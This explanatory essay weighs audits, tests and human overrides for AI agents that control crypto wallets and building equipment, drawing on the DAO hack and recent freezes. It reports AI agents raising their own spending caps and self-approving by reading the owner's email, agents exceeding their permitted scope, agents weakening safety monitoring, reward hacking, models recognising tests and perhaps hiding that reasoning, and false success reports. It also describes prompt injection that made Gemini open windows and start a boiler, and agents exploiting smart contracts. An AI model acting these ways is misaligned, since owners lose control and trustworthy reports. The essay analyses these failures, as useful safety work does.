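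Two months later, Mythos Preview succeeded on all 12 of its contracts. The two tests are not directly comparable, because SCONE-bench allows eight tries and starts the agent with plenty of simulated money. But it is no longer safe to assume that agents can find flaws but not exploit them.

### AI compared with human auditors

Mansouri's test at Dedaub is more useful to someone deciding whether to pay for an audit. In November 2026 he reported how various AI agents had done when given the code from Dedaub's eight earlier audits but not the auditors' reports. The auditors had found 61 serious bugs. The agents together found 32 of these and another 16 that the auditors had missed.

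| Severity | Serious bugs known in total | Auditors found | Agents together found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Critical | 8 | 8 | 6 |
| High | 16 | 14 | 13 |
| Medium | 53 | 39 | 29 |
| **All** | **77** | **61** | **48** |

These figures also give a rough idea of how much an audit misses. The auditors had caught 32 of the 48 bugs the agents found, or two-thirds. If they caught two-thirds of all the bugs, the 61 they found would imply a total of about 92, including about 15 that neither the auditors nor the agents found. The real total could be higher, because people and AI probably both find the most conspicuous bugs. This estimate rests on only eight projects, and each agent ran once.

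A single agent did much worse than the group. On the six Solidity projects, the typical agent found 45% of the auditors' serious bugs, up from 23% in June. The bugs that all the agents missed were mostly of medium severity and tended to involve accounting, business logic or a project's own specification, where a reviewer has to know what the code is supposed to do. EVMbench's results suggest that people can help here, since their hints raised one agent's score on thefts from 65.2% to 95.7%.

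Most of these researchers have a commercial interest in the subject. Dedaub and OpenZeppelin sell audits, OpenAI and Anthropic sell models, and Zhou, who worked on the retest with Peng, is at the security firm BlockSec. But Mansouri reports results unfavorable to his employer, Dedaub, whose auditors missed 16 serious bugs. He says the eight audits took place before Dedaub began using AI, so they don't show what auditors and AI can find together.

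### Who gains from faster searches

Mansouri thinks AI can already do a lot in a bug bounty, where a searcher needs only one serious bug in any project, but can't yet replace an audit, which is supposed to find as many bugs as possible in one project. A thief's task is more like the bounty, because at $1.22 a contract, a thief can try thousands and ignore the failures.

The developers of a new contract also have an advantage, because they can search it for flaws before anyone puts money in. Mansouri reports that a single request to a leading model costs $13 to $22 per 10,000 lines of code, while Dedaub's most elaborate system costs about $756. Even the higher price is small for a project that expects to hold millions of dollars.

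Sirer's warning that AI will outpace the people who fix flaws is most convincing for contracts that already hold money, especially if nobody maintains them. When GPT-5 and Sonnet 4.5 found their two new flaws, the researchers wrote to the developers of one contract and got no reply, though an anonymous white hat eventually rescued the money. The researchers could find no way to contact the developer of the other contract, and a real attacker took about $1,000 from it four days after the discovery. The repairs would probably have been easy to write, but nobody who could apply them was available.

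### What a test can establish about an agent

An AI agent's model has no payment rule for an auditor to read, so testers give the agent tasks and count its mistakes. In the experiment with Circle's wallets, for example, Claude Opus 5.5 was the only one of ten models that never raised its own spending cap in 20 runs. How much this result establishes depends on a simple formula:

chance of no failures in n runs = (1 − failure rate)^n

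A model that raised the cap 14% of the time would have about a 5% chance of completing 20 runs without raising it. So 20 clean runs make a failure rate above 14% unlikely, but they can't distinguish a 10% rate from zero. The table applies the same standard to longer tests.

| Runs without a failure | Highest failure rate that remains plausible | Failures in 10,000 payments at that rate |
|---|---|---|
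| 20 | 14% | 1,400 |
| 300 | 1% | 100 |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 10 |

Even 3,000 clean runs are informative only if the agent's later work resembles the test. Few testers would have thought to include a crash like the one before Lobstar Wilde's mistake. A low average failure rate also offers little protection against an attacker who can search for the rare message that makes the agent fail.

Small changes in the setup can also affect a test's result. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5 reports that the model did best on Vending-Bench, a test in which it runs a simulated vending machine business, at its "high" effort setting, not at "max". In Peng and colleagues' tests, GPT-5.2 was 8 percentage points better at robbing contracts on low effort than on the highest. A test result therefore applies to a particular model with particular settings and software, and the company that runs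 the model can change any of them after the test.

An owner can partly deal with unannounced changes to the model. Allen and colleagues describe trusted computers, which can produce a certificate that a given program turned a given input into a given output. Such a certificate could show that the model making the payments is the one the testers examined, but not that its decisions are good.

AI companies test whether agents stay within their authority. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports an experiment in which a model faced a difficult or impossible task and could go beyond the target it had permission to work on. GPT-5.6 Sol, without the safeguards OpenAI uses in its products, did so 48% of the time, and GPT-6 Astra never did. The experiment did not involve money, but an agent that raises its own spending cap to pay an invoice makes a similar mistake. In an update six days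 after publication, OpenAI added that an absence of observed failures "does not establish reliability across settings".

### Models that recognise a test

An AI model might behave better because an auditor is watching, which a contract can't do. OpenAI uses the word "metagaming" for a model's reasoning about grading or oversight outside the scenario in front of it. Metagaming is harmless in itself, but a model has to do it before it can deliberately get around a safeguard, and it may not always write the reasoning down.

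Researchers measure the problem by reading the notes a model writes to itself as it works. Apollo Research, an independent testing group, found that GPT-5.6 Sol mentioned the possibility of an alignment test in 16% of samples, compared with 43% for an early version of GPT-5.5, according to Forkast. The drop could mean that the newer model detected fewer tests, or that it detected them without mentioning them in its notes.

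Mentions of being tested then rose again. Transformer reports that GPT-6 Astra made them much more often than GPT-5.6 Sol, even though it writes down less of its reasoning. Apollo concluded that Astra's low rates of misbehaviour were not substantial evidence about its alignment either way. The blogger thezvi reports in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* that OpenAI found still more signs of test awareness in GPT-6.2 Astra in November 2026. He expects that later versions will always know when they are being tested unless OpenAI changes course.

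More realistic tests can help. Digital Today's *OpenAI unveils Deployment Simulation to predict AI risks ahead of GPT-5.6 launch* describes a method that recreates the conditions of ordinary use as closely as possible. GPT-5.2 had identified OpenAI's older tests as tests 99.72% of the time, and the new method sharply reduced that rate. When OpenAI compared its predictions with what happened after release, they were wrong by a factor of ten or more in only one case, a way of cheating on tasks that OpenAI named "Calculator Hacking". These results are encouraging for common problems, but an agent with a large wallet could still lose everything through a rare one.

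### Auditing the software around the agent

Some people conclude that nobody can audit an agent the way they audit a contract. No test covers all the messages a model might receive, and a clean result may mean only that the model detected the test. Allen and colleagues expect defences inside the model to prove inadequate as agents gain more autonomy and access. By this reasoning, certifying an agent as "audited" could do harm if it leads people to trust the agent with more money.

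Others reply that an owner doesn't need to audit the model if auditable code controls the payments. Allen and colleagues themselves propose adding checks at the level of the whole system. Audits can find flaws in code that controls payments, as one did in Ghosh's guard for smart accounts. Auditors can also prove properties of such code, for instance that no sequence of requests from the agent can move more than $200 in a day. Given the experiment with Circle's wallets, they would also have to check who can change the limit.

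An audit of the limits can't establish whether the agent will spend the $200 sensibly. For that, the owner needs evidence about its behaviour, which the hopeful side would get by letting the agent work with small sums of real money. An owner who lets an agent make 300 payments of $1 risks at most $300, if the limits hold. If all 300 payments are correct, that is fairly good evidence that the agent makes mistakes less than 1% of the time on that kind of work. The agent is also doing its real job, so the owner has less reason to worry that it is behaving well only for a test.

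Such a trial is much better evidence about accidents than about attacks, because few thieves will put much effort into a wallet that holds $300. In SCONE-bench, the value of a theft depended mainly on how much the contract held, not on how complicated its code was, so thieves have good reason to target the largest balances. An agent with a perfect record on small payments may therefore never have faced a determined attacker. If its owner then gives it $50,000, attackers will have their first good reason to try.

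## Whether a person can step in before the money is gone

An agent with a clean record on small payments may still lose a large one, so its owner also needs an override, a way for people to stop or reverse the agent's actions. An override works only if someone notices the loss, there is time to act before the money is out of reach, someone has the power to step in, and other people accept the use of that power.

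### How much time there is

The time condition is the easiest to put into numbers:

time until the money is out of reach > time to notice + time to agree + time to act

In 2016, a lock designed for another purpose kept the attacker from moving the stolen ether for about 41 days, and Ethereum's users needed 33 of them to complete the hard fork. People had noticed the theft within hours, and enough of the network backed the fork to carry it out and have it accepted. Without the lock, the attacker could have sold the ether the same afternoon, and the fork would have had to take it from its buyers.

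When agents have lost money, people have had much less time to step in. The stranger who received Lobstar Wilde's tokens sold them all within about fifteen minutes. Even if the agent's owner had been watching, he could not have cancelled the transfer. Most of the money from Grok's wallet was returned, but apparently because people had identified the attacker, not because anyone could reverse the payment.

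Human thieves can be just as fast. On 1 April 2026, thieves took about $285 million from Drift, a trading service on the Solana blockchain, in 31 withdrawals over twelve minutes, according to the law firm Travers Smith's *DeFi exploits, on-chain interventions, and the private key*. At that average rate, each minute of delay in stopping the theft would cost nearly $24 million.

### Losses that Ethereum's users left alone

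Many wallets made by Parity Technologies, an Ethereum software company, relied on one shared contract for their code. In November 2017 a user took control of that contract and destroyed it, apparently by accident. The wallets still held about 514,000 ether, then worth some $150 million, but they no longer had the code to pay it out.

The loss was public knowledge, nobody could steal the ether, and a hard fork could have restored the missing code, but the repair lacked support. In an April 2018 poll of ether owners, 55% of the ether voted was against the repair, and Ethereum's developers never adopted it. The trapped money was about half a percent of all ether, whereas The DAO had held nearly 14%, so a second exception to the rules would have helped far fewer people.

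In February 2025 the cryptocurrency exchange Bybit lost $1.5 billion, mostly in ether. The FBI blamed North Korean hackers, according to Associated Press' *Blockchain intelligence firms link North Korea to $6.3B hack on Binance* (2026). Arthur Hayes, a founder of the exchange BitMEX, publicly asked Buterin to roll Ethereum back. Tim Beiko, who coordinated Ethereum's developers, explained that this was not practical because the Bybit thieves, unlike the attacker in 2016, could move the ether at once, and it soon mixed with other people's trades. Undoing the theft would have undone those trades too. About 3% was recovered, according to Basis Desk's *Tether, Circle, Arbitrum Freeze 44% of Stolen Binance Funds* (2026).

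### Freezes by validators and councils

The people who run some newer networks have been more willing to step in. On 22 May 2025 a thief took about $223 million from Cetus, a trading service on the Sui blockchain. The thief quickly moved about $60 million of it to Ethereum, according to Analytics Insight's *Sui Validators Approve Cetus Recovery Plan to Unlock $162M in Frozen Funds*. Sui's validators, who run the network's computers, then ignored transactions from the thief's two accounts, which froze the other $162 million. Ethereum's developers had designed a similar freeze in June 2016 but dropped it when they learned it would expose the network to attack.

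A week after the theft, validators with 90.9% of the stake (the deposits that set the weight of each validator's vote) agreed to take the money back without the thief's signature. The Sui Foundation, which organised the vote, left out its own stake. An upgrade let another address act for the thief's accounts in two specified transactions only. The money was to go to a wallet that needed four of six keys. Cetus, the foundation and the security firm OtterSec would each hold two. Jakobson likened the vote to The DAO's fork in *Sui Validators Vote to Restore $162 Million to Hacked Cetus Users*, but Sui did not split into two chains.

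A much smaller group acted after the theft from Kelp DAO, a service that issues tokens backed by ether. On 18 April 2026, thieves forged a message between blockchains to get unbacked tokens worth about $292 million, then borrowed ether against them. They moved some of the ether to Arbitrum, a layer-2 network that processes transactions separately and records the results on Ethereum.

Arbitrum has a Security Council of twelve people, any nine of whom can change the network's contracts immediately. Late on 20 April the council moved the thieves' 30,766 ether to an address they could not use. The ether was worth $71.1 million, according to The Block's *Arbitrum freezes $71 million worth of ETH stolen in Kelp DAO exploit* (2026). According to Arbitrum's *Security Council Emergency Action* (2026), the council used a single transaction to change the contract that passes messages from Ethereum to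 Arbitrum so that the council could send a payment in the thieves' name, send that payment, and restore the original contract.

The council had time to act because the thieves had left the ether on Arbitrum. Griff Green, a council member who had helped rescue The DAO's ether ten years earlier, said the council acted after "countless hours of debates", which a twelve-minute theft would not have allowed.

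Returning the ether was harder than freezing it. On 1 May, lawyers for creditors with unpaid court judgments against North Korea served an order that barred Arbitrum from moving it. They argued that the ether was North Korean property because North Korea's hackers had stolen it. Arbitrum's token holders still voted to release it to Kelp's victims, with 90.96% in favour (The Block, *Arbitrum DAO approves $70 million ETH release for Kelp DAO recovery*, 2026). Bankless counted about 35 more days of voting and compulsory delays before the ether could move. A judge let that process continue but did not decide whether the creditors could claim the ether, according to The Defiant.

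### Freezes by companies

Stablecoin companies did most of the freezing after the Binance theft of 29 October 2026. Reuters' *Blockchain analysis firm TRM says N. Korea behind $6.3 bil. Binance crypto* (2026) reports that most of the $6.3 billion left in about 20 minutes. Novaknown's *Binance's $6.36bn Hack* (2026) reports that Tether froze $971 million of its token 37 minutes after the main withdrawals, and Circle froze $823 million of USDC three minutes later. Each company controls a list of blocked addresses in its token's contract. Unlike Circle's contract, Tether's also lets the company destroy frozen tokens and issue new ones to the victim. Basis Desk says Tether has returned about $1.2 billion this way over the years.

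Nobody keeps a list like this for bitcoin or for ether on Ethereum itself. The attacker still held about $2.4 billion, nearly all of it in these two currencies, according to TRM Labs' *North Korea Steals USD 6.36 Billion From Binance in the Largest Hack* (2026). The newsletter post *Binance’s $6.4B hack* (crypto research regulation lab, 2026) describes one trade in which the attacker gave up $325 million of Tether's freezable token for ether worth about $285 million. The attacker presumably accepted this 12% loss because a freeze seemed likely.

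Arbitrum's council stepped in again and moved ether and Arbitrum tokens, which Brooks values at $30 million in *Arbitrum’s $30M Recovery Exposes Centralization Risks* (2026). According to CoinLab's *Arbitrum DAO vote to give Binance 8,426 ETH, 74.6M ARB hits quorum* (2026), a vote on returning the funds to Binance reached its minimum turnout on 2 December and was due to close two days later, followed by a delay of at least 18 days.

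Courts are more useful now than in 2016, when The DAO's investors had no known thief to sue. A court in Abu Dhabi granted Binance a worldwide freezing order for $6.5 billion against unidentified thieves. Binance keeps an accompanying list of 26,000 linked addresses, according to DL News' *Binance obtains $6.5 billion freezing order for stolen crypto*. The order is useful mainly because the court can direct it at companies. Unchained's *Abu Dhabi Ruling Gives Binance a Legal Path to Reclaim Billions Frozen* (2026) reports that 18 companies, including Circle, had to keep stolen tokens locked.

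An English court went further after the 2022 theft of $320 million from Wormhole, a service for moving money between blockchains. Some of the proceeds were in Oasis, a financial application. Travers Smith describes how the court ordered the company behind Oasis to recover them through a known flaw in its own code. The white hats of 2016 had done something similar without a court's permission.

The table compares these cases. A freeze stops the money from moving but does not return it. On 22 November, Radar Digital's *Binance hack* (2026) reported that Binance would not confirm how much it had recovered.

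| Case | Amount lost | Who could step in | Share stopped or recovered | What happened next |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **The DAO**, 2016 | 3.6 million ether | Ethereum's developers, miners and users together | All of it | The hard fork returned it |
| **Parity**, 2017 | 514,000 ether, about $150 million | The same groups | None | Ether owners voted against a repair |
| **Bybit**, 2025 | $1.5 billion | Nobody who could act in time on Ethereum | About 3% | Ethereum's rules stayed the same |
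| **Cetus**, 2025 | $223 million | Sui's validators | About 73% | Validators voted to return it |
| **Kelp DAO**, April 2026 | $292 million | Nine of Arbitrum's twelve council members | About 24% | Token holders voted to return it, but creditors also claimed it |
| **Binance**, October 2026 | About $6.3 billion | Tether, Circle and Arbitrum's council | About 45% | Courts and votes were still deciding in early December |

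Stolen money is easier to freeze if the agent held it in a stablecoin rather than ether, or on Arbitrum rather than on Ethereum itself. But in each of these cases that led to a freeze, thieves had taken more than $200 million, and twelve council members are unlikely to rewrite a network's contracts for someone whose agent has lost $500.

### Payments that a bank can stop

Banks and card companies handle $500 problems every day, and they can often reverse a payment, as Marino and Juels point out. Customers expect them to step in, so nobody has to win a vote first. Torpey (2026) remarked in *Masks Off* that the cryptocurrency industry had responded to the Binance theft much as a bank would. But even at a bank, a wire transfer can be very hard to recover once the recipient has withdrawn the money.

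*AI Agents Payment Authority Pushed by Walmart and Banks* (Cross, 2026) reports that the American banks JPMorgan Chase, Citigroup and Bank of America and the broker Charles Schwab let outside agents read customers' accounts but not move money from them. Schwab's chief executive, Rick Wurster, said the firm blocks a double-digit number of unauthorised login attempts by agents each week. That number is small for a broker with tens of millions of accounts, so either few customers have tried to give agents access or many agents look like ordinary customers when they log in.

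Other companies want to let agents pay under supervision. In October 2026 Walmart announced a feature that lets customers cap an agent's spending or approve each purchase. The payment processor FIS Global recommended giving each agent its own virtual card with a spending limit, a list of allowed shops and an expiry date.

Reversing a payment also leaves someone with the loss. Cross says that when a customer disputes an agent's purchase, the shop bears the cost by default under card network rules written for human buyers. PYMNTS's *AI Agents Can Move Money, But They Can't Pay for Their Mistakes* (2026) explains that software has no legal personality in the United States, so courts have to hold a user, developer or company responsible. Companies that could bear the loss therefore have a financial reason to prevent bad payments, but when an agent sends ether from its own account, only the agent's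 owner does.

### Asking a person first

An owner can make time to step in on any payment system by having the agent wait for a person's approval. Margaret Mitchell and three colleagues at the AI company Hugging Face argued in a 2025 paper that nobody should develop fully autonomous agents. They think the risks to people grow as people give up more control, and that leaving a person some control offers a better balance of risk and benefit. They cite a false alarm in 1980, when American computers showed more than 2,000 incoming Soviet missiles. People discovered the mistake by comparing different warning systems.

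This suggests that a person should approve every large payment an AI agent makes. Requiring approval would probably have prevented Lobstar Wilde's mistake, since few owners would agree to send everything their agent held to a stranger whose uncle was sick.

Critics reply that people soon approve requests out of habit. Anthropic reported in March 2026 that users of Claude Code, its coding agent, approve 93% of the agent's requests for permission. It had also found, in a study published that February, that new users let the agent work without asking in about 20% of sessions, and experienced users in more than 40%.

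But a 93% approval rate doesn't prove that people are careless. Suppose an agent makes 1,000 requests and 10 of them are harmful. A perfect reviewer would approve the other 990, or 99%. Someone who approved 93% at random would let through about nine of the ten harmful requests and refuse about 69 good ones. To tell careful reviewers from careless ones, researchers would need to know how many harmful requests they refuse.

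Anthropic also found that experienced users interrupted the agent more often than new users, in about 9% of turns compared with 5%. The experienced users seem to have switched from checking every step to watching for trouble. This can work well for code, because a programmer can usually undo a bad change. It works much less well for blockchain payments, which are final before anyone can interrupt.

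Even an attentive person can approve the wrong thing. Several people at Bybit had to sign the transaction that led to its $1.5 billion loss. Their screens showed a routine transfer, but they were signing a change that gave the thieves control of the wallet. The people who caught the false alarm in 1980 could compare it with a second source. Someone who sees only an agent's own description of a payment can't do that, so the approval request should come from separate software that reads the amount and payee directly from the transaction.

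People are also likely to review requests more carefully if they get fewer of them. Cross describes systems that send a payment to a human reviewer only if it exceeds a set amount. If an agent makes 200 payments a day and each takes 30 seconds to check, the owner spends 100 minutes a day on approvals. If only four payments exceed the threshold, the owner can spend five minutes on each and finish in 20. The owner still needs a cap on total spending, to catch payments kept just below the threshold.

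### Keeping the override away from the agent

None of this helps if the agent can interfere with the override. In the experiment with Circle's wallets, agents approved their own requests by reading the owner's email. In October 2026 OpenAI disclosed that some of its agents had weakened the company's own safety monitoring. Interference like this can cause an owner to miss a bad payment even if the agent meant no harm.

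Alerts, like approvals, should therefore reach the owner through a channel the agent doesn't control. The owner also needs a way to block payments at the wallet company or the bank, because turning off the agent's server won't stop a thief who already has the agent's key. This block should work even if the agent's software has failed.

### The danger of the power itself

The thieves who robbed Drift got in through its Security Council, the people who held its emergency powers. They posed as a trading firm, met Drift's contributors at conferences in several countries, and deposited over $1 million of their own money to win trust. They then obtained signed approvals from the council that worked like a blank cheque, and used the council's powers to remove the limits on withdrawals. Drift didn't require a delay between approving a change and carrying it out, so nobody had a chance to object.

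Arbitrum's council used its power openly, but several people who replied to its announcement of the Kelp freeze were uneasy. Robby Greenfield, who supported the decision, pointed out that the council had shown it could act in the name of any address, and that nothing limited this power to recovering stolen money. Others asked for published rules on when the council may act and who can request it. Most other layer-2 networks raise the same concern, since 79 of 83 give users no time to withdraw before a change takes effect, according to figures from the tracking site L2BEAT reported by Basis Desk.

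A compulsory delay would protect users from a dishonest or deceived council, but it would also give thieves time to get away with the money. Sui's validators limited their power more tightly by authorising only two transactions, and they could take a week to do it because the money was already frozen. A network could combine the two approaches by letting a small group freeze money quickly but requiring a wider vote to move it. Arbitrum comes close to this in practice, although its council has the technical power to both freeze and move money.

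People who freeze money can also make mistakes. Daodu (2026), in *Tether and Circle Froze $2.3 Billion in Hours After the Binance Hack*, reports that some of the wallets the companies targeted did not belong to hackers. Santi (2026), in *Crypto*, calls such freezes private justice without a judge or a deadline, and notes that the issuers earn interest while the money is locked. He accepts that freezing stolen money protects victims, but a mistaken freeze could leave someone unable to pay the rent. Travers Smith warns that an innocent person who loses money in a recovery may have a claim against whoever received it, and possibly against the people who ordered the transfer.

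This legal risk could make people reluctant to use an override, or to hold the power at all. ForkLog reports that the New York court order over Kelp's ether treated Arbitrum DAO as a general partnership, whose partners can be personally liable for its debts. CoinLab says the return of the money in the Binance case depends on agreements to cover the council's members against legal claims.

An agent's owner can avoid much of this danger by giving the wallet company, or a trusted friend, the power to pause payments but not to redirect them. A thief who gained that power could block the owner's payments and perhaps demand a ransom, but could not take the money in the wallet.

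## AI agents in charge of heating, doors and locks

The DAO grew out of Slock.it's plan to connect smart locks to the blockchain so that people could pay a lock directly to rent, buy or share whatever it secured. Jentzsch says the company called this the Universal Sharing Network and meant to build it around the Ethereum Computer, a small home server. Bitcoin Magazine's *Slock.it to Introduce Smart Locks Linked to Smart Ethereum Contracts* described possible services like Airbnb and Uber with no company in the middle.

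Slock.it hoped The DAO would pay for this. In crypto.news' *Feature Interview*, Tual gave the Ethereum Computer as an example of a proposal to the fund, though he stressed that The DAO was free to turn Slock.it down. *Second Life?* reports that after the fund collapsed, one unidentified investor put $2 million into Slock.it to build the network.

With a lock of this kind, a program that nobody could edit would have controlled a real door. If the program had a flaw like The DAO's, a hard fork could have corrected its record of who had paid, but could not have recovered anything a burglar had stolen. The owner could, however, have called a locksmith without needing the agreement of Ethereum's users, which a hard fork would have required.

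### How building controls work

Heating and cooling run in a loop. A sensor measures the temperature, a controller compares it with a target called the set point, and a valve or motor responds. In one Japanese office, the set point was 23°C, and the equipment began to heat or cool the room once the temperature had been 1.5°C off for three minutes. Supervisory software adjusts the controllers' set points across the building.

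*Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025), published by the American cybersecurity agency CISA and eight partner agencies, describes similar layers in industrial systems. Predictive models usually run close to the equipment, while language models are usually used in the business offices, sometimes on data copied from the equipment. An AI system that can change only a set point can do less harm than one that can rewrite the controller's program.

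Some safety devices don't depend on any of this software. Many boilers have a separate cut-out that stops the burner if the water gets too hot. Builders often wire magnetic door locks so that a fire alarm cuts the power and releases the door. If such a device has no network connection, no message can change its limit. The spending caps on Circle's wallets were weaker because agents could raise them. But a cut-out only protects against overheating, so it won't detect that the heating has been off all weekend.

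### Google's data centres

Google let an AI system control cooling in several data centres years before today's language-model agents existed. The system started in 2016 by recommending changes, which operators found laborious to carry out. By 2018 it was changing the cooling itself (Gamble and Gao, 2018, *Safety-first AI for autonomous data centre cooling and industrial control*).

Every five minutes, the system collected readings from thousands of sensors and predicted how different actions would affect energy use. It discarded actions if its predictions had low confidence or if they broke limits set by the operators. It then sent the chosen action to the data centre, where the local control system checked it against a second set of limits before carrying it out.

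Operators could turn off AI control at any time, and ordinary rules would take over. If the AI broke a safety limit, the system automatically switched to a neutral state. Google also kept the AI within a narrower range than the equipment allowed, which gave up some savings for safety, much as a low spending cap does. By Google's own figures, the improvement in cooling efficiency still grew from 12% when direct control launched to about 30% nine months later.

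Pausing an agent that controls a wallet usually leaves the money where it is, but servers keep producing heat when the AI that cools them stops. The fallback therefore had to take over the cooling. An override for a building needs a working replacement for the AI as well as an off switch.

### A language model in a Yokohama office

The best-known trial of a language model in a working building was in an office in Yokohama in early 2024. In *Office-in-the-Loop* (Sawada, Mizuno and colleagues, 2025), GPT-4 proposed set points for seven heating and cooling units every two hours. Thirty people worked in the office, with about 19 present on a typical day. They rated their comfort from −3 (cold) to +3 (hot), and the model received these ratings along with sensor readings and its own earlier choices.

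GPT-4 only suggested settings. The researchers ran each request ten times and used the most common answer. Human operators checked that the settings were safe, and people then changed the thermostats. In a second version, GPT-4 also received a description of a map showing where people were and which areas were warm.

| Method | Electricity per day | Saving | Discomfort score (0 is ideal) |
|---|---|---|---|
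| Constant 23°C | 82.4 kWh | – | 1.18 |
| GPT-4 | 42.9 kWh | 48% | 0.87 |
| GPT-4 with the map | 53.6 kWh | 35% | 0.87 |

The savings remained after the researchers adjusted for outdoor temperature and the number of people present, but it is unclear how much of the savings came from using a language model. On 7 March, for instance, GPT-4 chose settings between 20°C and 22°C and turned some units off. A simple timer with a lower set point would also have saved energy, but the trial did not include one for comparison.

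Without the map, GPT-4 could also turn off the heating in an area where people were sitting, because it could detect them only if they sent a rating. This may partly explain why that version saved more. The discomfort score might not reveal the problem, since it also depended on people responding.

In an early test with invented temperatures, GPT-4 assigned more cooling to a 19°C room than to a 23°C room, although the target was 22°C. It put the rooms in a consistent order in only about 30% of tries. Newer models would probably do better, but they can still make different decisions. When the researchers gave two later models the information from 7 March, both kept all seven units on at a point where GPT-4 had turned three off.

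The trial's limits were also weaker than Google's. The researchers told GPT-4 in its prompt to stay between 18°C and 26°C, but a model can fail to follow such an instruction, so the real safeguard was the human check. *Large Language Models for HVAC Operations in Building Energy Systems* (Neubauer, Hong and colleagues, 2026) concludes that prompts alone cannot enforce limits on comfort or equipment. It proposes that the model suggest set points and a physics-based controller approve them.

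### Whether language models are ready to run buildings

*ThermoLLM* (2026), which proposes its own controller, cites the Yokohama results as evidence that control by language models is already "highly feasible". It also says earlier studies did not test consistency over repeated runs, different models, delays or costs. This is a little unfair to Sawada and colleagues, who compared three models on one day's data and reported a running cost of at most $3.62 a day. Its criticism about varied conditions is stronger, since the trial covered one large room in one winter.

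Neubauer and colleagues are much more cautious. They reviewed 66 studies of language models in heating, cooling and ventilation, published between 2023 and March 2026, and judged none of them ready for industry to adopt. Three were close, including two on the Yokohama office. Of the 15 studies mainly about control, 12 used only simulations. One of these 12 was described as a field study of a hospital's cooling plant, but the system was tested on a simulation of the plant.

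The two papers disagree less than they seem to, because a method can work in one supervised office without being ready to run thousands of buildings unsupervised. Neubauer and colleagues see better prospects in more modest tasks, such as fixing inconsistent sensor names and finding answers in equipment manuals. Their review covers peer-reviewed research, so it may miss commercial systems whose makers have published nothing.

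Speed need not be a major obstacle. One system in the review took about two seconds per decision, which is fast enough for equipment that operators switch on or off over several minutes. It is too slow for controls that react within a fraction of a second, but ordinary controllers already handle those well.

### Windows, lights and a boiler

Household assistants have directly controlled equipment for some time, with fewer checks than in Yokohama. Nassi, Cohen and Yair (2025), in *Invitation Is All You Need!*, used prompt injection to make Google's assistant Gemini open the windows of an apartment, start the boiler and switch the lights on and off. These were three of the 14 attacks they demonstrated, all on their own accounts. Most of the others affected information, such as the user's email or calendar.

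The researchers rated the windows as the most serious of the three because a burglar could climb in. They considered the boiler and lights a moderate safety problem. They rated 73% of all the threats they analysed as a high to critical risk before any new defences.

Google had already barred Gemini from some actions on locks, doors, gates, garage doors and cameras, according to rules that the programmer Simon Willison quoted in a November 2024 blog post (Willison, 2024). Google's help page still says that Gemini can't unlock a door or complete a security action that needs a PIN, and warns people not to rely on it where a failure could cause injury.

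These rules covered the door of the test apartment but evidently not the windows. The DAO had a similar gap because its curators' list covered payments to contractors but not splits.

On 22 February 2025, Nassi and colleagues told Google about the attacks, and Google asked for 90 days to respond. It then required users to confirm more of the sensitive actions, including control of devices. It also improved its detection of suspicious links and added software to filter out malicious instructions. Google says it reran the original attacks, with many variations, to check that the defences worked.

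Google called the attacks "theoretical" in its statement, which understates them, because the researchers had recorded all 14 on video. Google described its wider approach in *Mitigating prompt injection attacks with a layered defense strategy* (2025). Nassi and colleagues say that the defences listed there were either absent or ineffective during their experiments. They estimate that a full set of defences would reduce the risk from attacks on the windows to medium and from attacks on the boiler to low, but this depends on their judgement of how hard a new attack would be. Google wrote in a later post that prompt injection is not a problem anyone can solve and move on from.

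Google (2026) announced in May that Gemini could carry out more actions in the home from a single command. Engadget's *Google updates Gemini for Home with AI-powered camera automations* reports that users can also have household devices respond to what a camera detects. Once a user has set up such a rule, it runs without a command.

A more ordinary fault appeared in September, according to Android Authority (2026). When some people used Gemini on a watch to control their homes, it reported success although nothing had happened. Anyone in the room can see that the light is still off, but checking the heating from another city requires a thermometer that reports separately from the assistant.

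### What officials ask for

CISA's guidance is for companies that run critical infrastructure, not households, but its definition of operational technology includes building management, fire control and door access. CISA and its partners write that language models "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions" in these systems. They ask operators to limit AI control of equipment unless a person is involved, and to make sure ordinary automation or manual control can take over.

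The agencies also warn that a fault in an AI system that controls equipment directly can get worse before anyone notices. People who rely on AI for years may forget how to run the equipment by hand, which would make manual control much less useful as a fallback. The agencies therefore want staff to keep practising manual control and to check the AI's output against other evidence, including their own senses.

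Another recommendation is to send data out of the equipment's network without giving the AI a permanent connection back in. Under a strict version of this rule, an outside AI could only advise, as in Yokohama. Google's 2018 arrangement would break the rule because its cloud system sent commands back. Operators would lose some convenience, but if an outsider misled the AI, a person would still have to accept the bad instruction before it took effect.

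The guidance is voluntary and doesn't settle how closely a person should supervise a low-risk system. A company could reasonably treat control of a meeting room's temperature differently from control of a fire door's release.

### How buildings differ from funds

Money, heating and locks differ in how quickly a bad command does harm and in what can stop it.

| | Fund that holds ether | Heating or cooling | Door lock |
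|---|---|---|---|
| **Time before serious harm** | Seconds to minutes | Often hours, but less for servers | Seconds, if an intruder is waiting |
| **What someone on the spot can do** | Stop later payments | Switch to ordinary controls | Lock the door by hand |
| **What may be impossible to undo** | The payment | Damage or illness from heat or cold | Theft or injury |
| **A limit outside the agent's reach** | Keep most of the money in another account | A hard-wired temperature cut-out | A separate bolt, though it could trap people in a fire |

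Heating usually leaves the most time to step in. If an agent turns off the heating in an empty house at 20°C and the house cools by half a degree an hour, it will take 30 hours to reach 5°C, when the owner might start to worry about frozen pipes. A separate alarm set to 12°C would go off after 16 hours, leaving another 14 to send a neighbour round, whereas the whole theft from Drift took twelve minutes.

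A neighbour who can reach the boiler can also switch it off without anyone's agreement, whereas returning The DAO's ether took a month of argument. This advantage shrinks if one company's assistant controls equipment in many homes, because the same fault could affect all of them at once and there may not be enough people to visit them.

Nassi and colleagues suggest giving users a button to reverse an assistant's action and a countdown during which they can cancel it. Both would work well for a light. A reversal button could also close a window, but it would not return anything stolen while the window was open. The hard fork could restore The DAO's investors to roughly their old position because their loss consisted of entries in a shared record, but changing a record cannot undo a physical injury.

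Locks are the hardest case because neither locked nor unlocked is always safe. A heating system can have a maximum temperature that is right on almost any day, but a door should open in a fire and stay shut during a burglary. On an ordinary day, whether to open it depends on who is outside and whether they have permission. This is much like deciding whether to make a payment, and a lock with no fault can still admit or refuse the wrong person.

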